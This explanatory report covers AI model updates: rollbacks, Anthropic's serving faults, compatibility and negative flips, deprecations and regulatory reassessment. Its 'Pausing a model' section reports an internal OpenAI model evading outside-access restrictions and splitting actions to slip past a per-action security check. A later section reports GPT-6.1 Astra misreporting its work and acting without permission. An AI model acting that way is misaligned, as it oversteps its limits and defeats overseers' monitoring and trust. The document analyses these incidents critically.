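Less obvious faults can last for weeks. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The first was a routing error that sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long ones. From 5 August it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.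 The third sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token.

Anthropic had run its usual evaluations and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users' reports were confusing because anyone sent to a wrong server tended to be sent there again, while other people noticed nothing. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Anthropic knew complaints were rising but couldn't link them to a particular change.

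The token fault shows how a rollback can work before anyone fully understands the problem. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a related bug. In August 2025 it removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug. Anthropic could roll back the change before fixing the deeper bug. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

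Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing error instead of rolling back. The rollout began on 4 September, but it did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September. On 12 September, before the rollout was complete, Anthropic wrote in a public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for every cause and saw no ongoing issues. A developer estimating the time to fix should count until the fix reaches the last users.

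| Fault | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: old instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July (bot disabled) | 16 hours |
| Claude: routing error | 5 August 2025 | 16 September (fixed on Anthropic's platform) | 42 days |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September (rolled back) | 8 days |
| Claude: discarded tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 (rolled back) | 9 and 17 days |
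| Claude Code: less thinking | 4 March 2026 | 7 April (rolled back) | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April (fixed) | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April (rolled back) | 4 days |

The Claude Code faults were in the programming tool around the model, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking because long waits made the program seem frozen. When users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first kept the new default and made the setting easier to find. Most users still didn't change it, so Anthropic restored the old default.

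The lost-reasoning fault came from an update meant to reduce computing costs. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, the tool repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic's engineers missed the bug at first because two unrelated experiments hid it. The last fault was a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing.

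These faults overlapped, so users saw a general decline with no clear cause. Willison (2026) observed in a note on Anthropic's post that two months of complaints had reflected real problems. A developer with several suspect updates can undo each one for a different small group of users and see which group's results improve. Anthropic found the harmful instruction in a similar way offline, by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and Anthropic immediately undid the change.

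### Pausing a model inside the company

A developer can also pause a model before the public has it. In 2026 OpenAI was testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and only OpenAI staff had access. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack messaging system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then posted there. Earlier models had given up, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

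In another case, the model got past a security check by splitting a task into steps so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI's controls at the time judged each action separately. The company paused internal use and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user has looked at it. It also turned the observed failures into new tests, made sessions easier for users to inspect, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks.

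Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI published no figures and tested the safeguards on the same kind of incidents it had built them from.

The severity judgement is also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. Grading only the outcome credits the safeguards for luck, so a developer should also grade what the action would have done if it had worked.

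The pause caused relatively little disruption because no outside customers depended on the model. OpenAI doesn't say when it noticed the problem or when the pause began, so outsiders can't compare its response time with xAI's or Anthropic's. OpenAI reported on 20 July 2026 that limited access had resumed several weeks earlier and that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

### When the old version no longer fits

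While a new version of a model is in use, the system around it changes too. If the developer then restores the old version, it may no longer work with that system.

Qin and colleagues, who tested upgrades on a simulated robot arm, distinguish four ways in which a new version can fail to fit its system:

- Interface: other programs send it requests in the wrong form.
- Policy: it does things that the existing safety rules don't cover.
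- Behaviour: it completes more tasks but takes more risks.
- Recovery: when it fails, the system can no longer stop it safely or return to the previous version.

The same problems can arise when a developer restores an old version. Customers may have rewritten their programs for the new version's tools, so the old version can't process their requests. The developer may have retrained a classifier on the new version's answers, so the classifier now misses harmful answers that only the old version gives. A rollback is also an update, so it needs at least a quick test.

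Recovery failures are the hardest to notice, because they have no visible effect until someone tries to roll back. Qin and colleagues describe a gripping skill whose new version squeezes 40 per cent harder and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. Each movement stays within the safety limits, and the robot succeeds more often. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so the update makes it harder to return to the old version.

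In the tests, the first screening stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades. Rollbacks succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, with similar rates for noisy sensors, delayed movements and unfamiliar object positions. The rate fell to 58 per cent when the system did not check beforehand that it could recover from a new version, and to 52 per cent when there was no monitoring after activation.

Those two lower rates are less certain, because Qin and colleagues calculated them from recordings of the full system. They did a small repeat of the experiment without monitoring and got results within two percentage points, but they don't report doing so for the recovery check. The percentages won't apply to chatbots, but the drop is large enough to suggest that developers should check that a rollback would work before they release an update. In the earlier example, a rollback is worth attempting only if its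 chance of success is above 46 per cent (1,000 divided by 2,160), so a 52 per cent chance leaves little room for error.

The best way to check that a rollback would work is to keep using the old version. If a developer keeps a small comparison group on it after full release to spot harms that emerge slowly, the developer also learns whether the old version still works with the current tools, classifiers and customer programs.

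### What a rollback cannot restore

**Serving capacity.** A rollback can be slow because the new version is using most of the machines the old version needs. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 machines and has 100 spare, and loading the old version onto a batch of machines takes half an hour. The developer loads it onto the spare machines and moves a tenth of the users there, which frees 100 machines for the next batch. Moving all the users takes ten rounds, or five hours. With 200 spare machines, it would take half as long.

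Suppose a developer has 1,100 machines and needs 1,000 of them to serve all its users with the new version. If the old version needs twice as many machines per user, all 1,100 can serve only 55 per cent of users. The developer then has to leave the others on the faulty version or turn them away. It may also have to repeat the rollback work for each type of hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and has to check changes to its serving software on each. Even OpenAI's rollback of the flattering version of GPT-4o, which went smoothly, took about a day.

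**Stored memory.** Restoring the old version of a model does not remove the notes that the new version wrote. Suppose a flattering version has recorded that a user likes to hear that his business plan is brilliant. The old version will read that note and may flatter him too. The developer should mark each note with the version that wrote it, so that it can find and delete the suspect ones.

Public conversations can have the same effect. xAI found that the faulty instructions made Grok repeat the views of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. A repaired chatbot that reads the same thread will still see those posts and its own earlier replies.

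**Actions already taken.** A rollback doesn't undo what a system has already done, such as sending an email or making Knight Capital's 4 million trades. The developer has to undo each action separately, which requires a record of them. Some actions can't be undone. If an agent has sent a confidential document to the wrong person, the most anyone can do is ask her to delete it.

Agents may also be in the middle of a task when the rollback starts. The developer can let them finish on the faulty version, stop them, or hand the task to the old version. Handing over is risky if the old version can't interpret the faulty version's notes, and stopping can leave a customer's database half converted. If the fault is serious, the developer should probably stop the agents anyway and have a person inspect what they left behind.

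Rolling back a model does not undo what others have learned from it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-horizon model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cited the post. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. Opus 4.7 read the post, used the method and credited the source. This was harmless because the method was a better way to train small language models. Withdrawing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a password or an attack technique.

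A faulty version can also affect later models. If it serves every user for four days, and the developer trains the next model on 30 days of conversations that include those four, about 13 per cent of the training data will come from the faulty version. The developer can leave that data out if it recorded which version produced each answer. Removing the faulty version's answers from web pages that other developers collect is much harder.

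**Copied weights.** Once people have downloaded a model's weights, as they did with GPT-2, the developer can't take them back, and those people can remove the model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of the most capable models keep control of the weights and look for other ways to give researchers access. If a partner company holds a copy, its contract should require it to follow the developer's restrictions.

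A drawback of the developer keeping control of a model is that users depend on the developer's decisions. By contrast, a hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep a version that works well for it, even if the developer withdraws that version elsewhere.

A developer can lose control of its model through theft, which may also affect its competitors. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, one company's weights leak, and people use the leaked model to invent jailbreaks for a different company's more capable model. The second company can't fix its filters fast enough and has to withdraw its model. It considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides against it, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

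## What happens to people and products that depend on the old version?

People who work with a model for months learn where it tends to be wrong. An update can make that knowledge out of date, so they may do worse with a better model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will soon return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Nobody tells the doctor, so she keeps accepting its predictions about them.

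### Counting the new mistakes

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips. Backward trust compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right.

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, but 6 per cent of all cases flip from right to wrong. Of every 80 cases that the old version got right, 74 stay right, so compatibility is 74/80, or 92.5 per cent. Another 11 per cent of cases must have flipped from wrong to right, since 80 − 6 + 11 = 85. In total, 17 per cent of cases flipped, although accuracy rose by only five points.

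These changes can hurt a product even though most of them are improvements. For example, an insurer might put 1,000 claims through the old version and find that all 200 mistakes are in claims written in foreign languages. Staff then check every such claim, and no mistake reaches a customer. The new version makes only 150 mistakes, but 60 of them are in claims that nobody checks, so those 60 reach customers.

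### A game with an unreliable partner

Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers who played a 150-round game alongside an AI called Marvin. In each round, Marvin classified an object as defective or not. The worker could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so workers could not learn to spot defects themselves and could only learn when to trust Marvin. It might, for example, be wrong about blue squares.

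Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents a round on average. After 75 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Some workers got a version with no new kinds of mistake, and their results improved. Others got a version that made mistakes on objects the old one had judged correctly, and they did worse than they would have with the old version. Their results recovered as they learned the new pattern of mistakes.

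If all of the updated Marvin's mistakes were new, a worker who kept following the old rule would earn 0.2 cents a round, compared with 3.4 cents for a worker who knew the new version perfectly.

An artificial game can't show how much an update would hurt a real team. A doctor can use her own judgement to spot some odd recommendations, but the workers in the game couldn't do this. However, the workers saw the result after every round. A doctor may wait a month to find out whether a patient has come back, so she would take much longer to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

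### Training for compatibility

Ordinary training isn't designed to preserve the old version's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, then replaced them with models trained on 5,000. The new models did better overall, but their compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also got right, ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. Few real updates involve such a large jump in data, so these figures are probably lower than usual.

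Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss. For each case that the old model got right, the penalty is λ times the new model's loss on that case. If λ is 1, a new mistake counts twice as much as a mistake that the old model also made. When they raised λ in their tests, compatibility at first improved with little drop in accuracy, but further improvements reduced accuracy more.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, extended the idea to language models. It looked at products built by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task, to a general model. When the general model changes, developers have to retrain the adapter. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but 10.3 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong.

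Their method starts from the new version's adapter and trains it further. Where the adapted model already predicts the right next token, training keeps it close to the ordinary new version; otherwise, training moves it towards the old version. The results below are percentages of test questions.

| Update and test | Accuracy: old | Accuracy: new | Accuracy: with MUSCLE | Flips: new | Flips: with MUSCLE |
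|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, language | 72.7 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, language | 69.8 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, mathematics | 30.0 | 48.2 | 50.7 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, mathematics | 3.4 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In several of these tests, accuracy rose along with compatibility. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combined knowledge from both versions. But a model that makes fewer mistakes overall will usually make fewer new ones too. If the Llama flip rate had fallen only in proportion to total mistakes, it would have dropped to about 7.8 per cent, so higher accuracy could account for more than half of the actual drop.

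In the last row, the teacher, Phi 1, could barely do the mathematics. Imitating it lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no flips. The old version may also pass on its biases, but the study didn't examine this. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar problem in classifiers that gain new categories, where protecting the old categories can leave the model worse at recognising the new ones.

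A customer who can only reach a model through an API can't use MUSCLE, which needs the models' internal probabilities. Another approach is to keep both versions running and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether a developer could predict which answers would flip in six updates to small open models, using questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They divide the number of flips by only the cases the old version got right, so the update in the first example would have a rate of 7.5 per cent by their measure and 6 per cent by Apple's.

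On a large multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence was a weak guide to which answers had flipped from right to wrong. When a flipped answer was compared with one that hadn't flipped, the confidence scores marked the flipped one as riskier 59 to 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The figure rose to between 82 and 85 per cent when the test used only questions that the old model had answered correctly, but a developer wouldn't know which questions those were in live use. Other signals, such as how far the two versions' probabilities differed, worked better for some programming tasks, but none worked best for every task and update.

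Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. On one mathematics test this caught 40 per cent of the flips, but it also lost correct answers that the new model had given. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of about three problems (1.8 percentage points) on a test of 164 programming problems. They also chose the warning signal after seeing the results. The method isn't yet reliable enough to replace testing by the customer.

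Changes outside the main model can also cause flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when a product replaces its retriever, the component that finds documents for a model to read. Search results can improve on average while some queries that used to work stop working.

### When users can't tell why the answer changed

Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, she sees a second patient who is the same in every relevant way, and the system gives a different diagnosis. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls this problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't say why the same input now gives a different output.

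The doctor now has to weigh the system's answer against its earlier answer as well as her own judgment. She can't safely assume that the newer answer is right. In the example where accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent, only the new version was right in 11 per cent of cases, and only the old version was right in 6 per cent. If the question has only two possible answers, the new version is therefore right in about 65 per cent of disagreements. That's a reason to lean towards the new answer, but a weak one when a patient's treatment depends on it.

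Most methods for explaining an AI system's output cover only the current version. Hatherley considers three remedies: explanations that cover both the old and new versions' outputs, reports that developers revise as the model changes, and updates designed for compatibility. Each has limits, as the results on compatibility training show for the third.

### Which changes should users hear about?

Users would soon stop reading notices if a developer announced every change. Cursor's users, for instance, could receive about 34 a week. Ferrario and Hatherley raise this objection themselves and propose a threshold instead. The developer records several measures of the system's behavior when it is first deployed, and after each update calculates how far they have moved from those first values. A change that takes the system outside its approved limits calls for a new assessment or a rollback. A smaller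 change that still passes the threshold calls for a notice to users.

Their example is a system that helps emergency staff decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. Staff have only minutes, so they rely on what they have learned about the system's behaviour over eight months. Then new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, and the developer retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and more of its borderline recommendations change.

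Under the proposal, staff would see a short banner saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. Tapping it would show which recommendations had changed, for whom and in which direction. Managers and auditors would get a fuller record. If a doctor who didn't know about the update later failed to transfer a patient who needed to be moved, investigators could find out whether the developer had sent a notice and whether the hospital had acknowledged it.

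The choice of measures matters as much as the threshold. Suppose accuracy rises from 91 to 92 per cent, transfers for patients over 75 rise from 20 to 28 per cent, and overnight alerts rise from 10 to 13 per cent of patients. The changes add up to 12 points, which would pass a threshold of 10. If the developer measured only accuracy, the total would be 1 point and staff would not be notified. The Llama update shows that accuracy can stay almost level while one answer in ten goes from right to wrong, so a developer should include the negative flip rate among its measures.

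Comparing each update with the first deployment catches gradual change, but once the system has moved past the threshold, every later update, however small, will trigger another notice unless the system happens to move back. The developer could avoid this by resetting the starting values each time users acknowledge a notice. A doctor who returns from six months' leave would then need a summary of everything that had changed since she left.

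### How long customers can keep an old version

Snapshots let customers put off an update, but they expire too. OpenAI's 2026 *Deprecation notice* listed several dated snapshots, including `gpt-4o-search-preview-2025-03-11`, which would shut down on 23 July. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement. Customers can keep using it until the shutdown date, after which requests to it fail.

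How much notice OpenAI gives before shutting down a model depends on the kind of model. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide for customers, OpenAI gives at least three months for chat and programming variants but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. For three older image models, it gave six months' notice, from 2 June to 1 December 2026. It first recommended `gpt-image-2` as the replacement, then later switched to two versions of `gpt-image-2.6`. Customers who had already tested `gpt-image-2` might therefore want to test again.

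Anthropic fixes the weights behind each model ID, so its customers can choose when to change models while the old one is available. Google instead sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor rather than letting them fail. This keeps products running, which suits a casual chatbot. For a medical or financial product, an error message may be safer than an answer from a model the customer hasn't tested.

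Customers need a period when both versions are available, because they can't work out from a developer's published scores which of their own cases the new version will newly get wrong. A firm could run 500 stored cases through both versions. If 6 per cent flipped from right to wrong, it would find about 30 new mistakes, enough to notice if most of them involved the same kind of request. The firm can't run this test if it gets advance notice of the change without access to the new model.

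### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they objected. Feedbagel's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other Older Models from ChatGPT* reproduces OpenAI's later statement that some subscribers had needed more time to switch models. GPT-4o stayed available for another six months.

The final retirement came on 13 February 2026, and customers got different amounts of notice. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported the plan on 30 January, two weeks ahead. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. Developers who used `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the chat version of GPT-4o in the API, had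 about three months. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* notes that other versions of GPT-4o stayed in the API, but the chat version was removed within days of the retirement in ChatGPT. A user willing to use the API could therefore still reach a version of GPT-4o, though not necessarily the one she was used to.

OpenAI's main argument for retiring GPT-4o was that few people still used it. The model made up only 0.1 per cent of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), a blogger's summary of the announcement. That figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because free users could no longer choose it. If 0.1 per cent of 500 million weekly users had relied on the model, that would still be half a million people.

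OpenAI encouraged these users to move to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, whose tone they could adjust. But OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, so anyone who switched to it on the last day had to move again after 26 days. A developer that asks users to give up a model they are attached to should at least recommend a successor it plans to keep.

The case also shows that measures of compatibility can overlook changes users care about. A negative flip rate measures how often the new version gets wrong what the old one got right, but people may miss the old model's manner. Preserving that manner isn't always desirable. OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users. A developer could ask users which version's answers they prefer and why, then decide which traits to keep.

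### The cost of keeping old versions

A model with few users is expensive to run per user because it takes up machines even when nobody is using it. Suppose keeping an old model available at all hours takes at least 20 machines, which is enough to serve 2 per cent of a service's users. If only 0.1 per cent still use it, each costs 20 times as much to serve as they would if the machines were fully used.

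Old versions also add to the developer's testing. A developer that releases a version every two months and keeps each for a year runs six versions at once. It then has to test any change to a shared tool or safety classifier with all six.

Keeping a model's weights unchanged also preserves their flaws. If a developer trains a new version to resist a jailbreak but leaves the old one open to everybody, attackers can use the old one. The developer can add a new classifier to the old version, but the classifier may block requests that a customer's product depends on, so the customer no longer has quite the system it tested.

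Storing a model costs much less than running it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could study a retired model or bring it back. But customers can't send requests to stored weights, so the commitment doesn't help a product that still needs the model.

Developers could reduce these costs by closing an old version to new accounts and keeping it, with current safeguards, for existing customers who show that they need it. They could charge those customers more as others leave. If a hospital's contract promises only three months' notice but testing a replacement takes five, the hospital might be willing to pay for two more months of access. But if attackers are already exploiting a serious flaw in the old version, the developer may have to withdraw it early, and the hospital will need the fallback it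 agreed on in advance.

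## Which updates should need a fresh safety assessment?

A developer can't repeat its full safety assessment every time it edits a system prompt, and few such edits would justify one. But the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users also looked minor. So developers and regulators need a way to tell, before release, which updates should get a fresh assessment.

### How many updates could raise risk?

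The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* examined 143 changelogs (public lists of changes) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It classified 61.1 per cent of the updates as potentially increasing systemic risk, because they added features, improved capabilities or widened access, and only 4.8 per cent as mainly about safety or security. In EU law, systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most capable general-purpose models, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help.

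The Future Society sorted the updates into eight types and linked each type to the sources of systemic risk that EU rules recognise. It proposed a review in proportion to the change. A comprehensive risk assessment would be needed for new capabilities (such as longer answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet), new features (web search in Mistral's Le Chat) and new platforms (a Gemini app for iPhones). Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would need a simplified assessment or none. Policy would encourage safety improvements.

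The 61.1 per cent is a judgement based on developers' descriptions, not a measured effect. The changelog percentages were probably calculated from a total other than 143, because they don't give whole numbers of changelogs (61.1 per cent of 143 is 87.4). The Future Society also measured performance, and found that updated models were on average 10.2 per cent more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3 per cent more accurate on mathematical reasoning. These tests don't measure danger, though a model that is better at mathematics may also be more dangerous.

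A changelog also records only what the developer meant to change. Judged by its description, the update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably have counted as a minor improvement and received little or no review, while the iPhone app, which brought the same model to more people, would have received a full review. The Future Society acknowledges that it is hard to define and measure changes well enough to keep large jumps in capability from escaping review.

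Its proposal would be demanding but feasible for a large developer. The five companies each published about 1.8 changelogs a month, so if 61 per cent led to a full assessment, each company would do about one a month. Cursor, which can release 34 versions a week, would need about 21 assessments a week at the same rate.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical devices. It used to approve only "locked" algorithms, and a manufacturer had to apply again to change one significantly. Now a manufacturer can describe future changes in a change-control plan in its first application, and the FDA approves them along with the device. The agency explains the process in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

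A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. It also specifies whether software will make the change automatically, and whether every device will change in the same way or adapt to its own hospital.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It links each change to a test and sets the pass mark in advance.
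- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of ContaCT, which alerts a specialist when a brain scan seems to show a blocked large vessel. At approval, it found 87 per cent of real blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 89 per cent of scans without one (its specificity). A plan for such a device could let the manufacturer retrain it on more scans of the same kind, or add a new make of scanner, as long as neither figure fell below its original level in tests on representative patients.

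If the new version failed those tests, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer would probably also need a new application to make a significant change that the plan didn't list. The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for ContaCT could not include turning it into a detector of brain tumours. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can have the device seized.

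The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment does not count, even if the system keeps learning after release.

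Change-control plans work best for narrow products. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining a chatbot can alter its answers on any subject, so nobody could list the effects beforehand. But a developer could write such a plan for one component of a chatbot. For example, Anthropic could have specified in advance that it would retrain Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions, provided the new version caught at least as many dangerous ones.

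### How small losses add up

Gradual decline can get past a regulator too. If each new version is allowed to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten approved updates can lower accuracy by ten points. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the previous one.

Feng and colleagues studied how this could happen with medical software. In their model, a new version is acceptable if no measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. They tested this rule in simulations with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity.

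In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the one before on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. If ContaCT were updated this way, its sensitivity and specificity would go from 87 and 89 to 84.5 and 90.25 after the first update, and to 85.75 and 87.75 after the second. Each version is acceptable compared with the one before, but the second is worse than the original on both measures. After 16 updates, the figures would be 77 and 79.

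Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies.

| Policy | What a new version is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | Approves every change |
| Reset | The last approved version | Declined steadily in the first simulation |
| Baseline | The first version | Worst in the second simulation |
| BAC (bad approval count) | Every approved version | Prevented the decline |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | Every approved version | Prevented the decline |

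In the ContaCT example, comparing each version with a fixed baseline would stop the decline at the second update. But in the second simulation, where versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better, the baseline policy did little better than approving every update, because even the bad versions compared well with the original. If accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent and then drops to 82, the new version still beats a fixed baseline of 80, despite the eight-point drop. A developer that updates every few hours should therefore compare each new version with the best earlier one as well as with a fixed baseline.

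The last two policies also limit errors from repeated testing. Under the reset policy, each test has up to a 5 per cent chance of approving an unacceptable version by luck, so a manufacturer that submitted 15 such versions could expect up to 0.75 bad approvals. Feng and colleagues set the BAC policy to allow an expected 0.2 in a window of 15 tests, or roughly 1.3 per cent per test if spread evenly. This stricter limit means that good updates also need stronger evidence. In the second simulation, the reset policy had the best average performance because it approved improvements more readily.

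The BABR policy relaxes the limit when a version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues require proven improvement because a manufacturer could otherwise inflate its number of approvals by switching back and forth between two similar versions. They also point out that manufacturers sometimes change a product for commercial reasons, for example to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with it.

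These guarantees assume that patients and data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out this weakness and studies approval rules for data that shift over time. A developer should run the old and new versions on the same recent cases. Otherwise, if the old version was scored on easier cases, a good update could look like a decline.

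Another difficulty is that developers test general-purpose models on far more than two measures. With 100 independent tests at the same 5 per cent level, almost every harmless update would fail at least one by chance. It is more practical to choose a few safety measures that must not get worse and allow small declines elsewhere.

The FDA's rules partly guard against bio-creep. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change-control plan, they must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. However, the agency doesn't intend to re-examine whether each planned change was adequate, so a lot still depends on the original pass marks.

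### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and decided not to release the update. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The new version was less likely to give up or cut corners on a task. But *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the model had become worse in two other respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

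Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Training an agent to keep going when it meets an obstacle can make it more likely to overstep, for example by deleting somebody's files, and training it to stay within scope can make it stop too often to get much done.

An average score could have hidden this. If an update gains ten points for persistence and loses three each for honesty and for asking permission, its average rises by 1.3 points, although most users would rather have a lazy assistant than one that misreports its actions. The update would fail Feng and colleagues' rule with a two-point margin. The press accounts give no scores, so it isn't clear how far GPT-6.1 Astra had declined or how much decline OpenAI would have accepted.

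The choice of predecessor for comparison also mattered. In OpenAI's earlier tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. A new model that was worse than Astra could still be better than Sol, so it might have passed a comparison with Sol. The decision also had little downside for users, because they could keep using Astra.

### Rules for the most capable models

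The EU's main rules on reassessing frontier models are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk. Before release, a developer that signs the Code identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It explains these decisions in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

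The developer has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially weakened. Examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or behaviour, for instance from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one
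- new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before release. It can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply, which is sensible because an update that only adds web search doesn't call for repeating every test.

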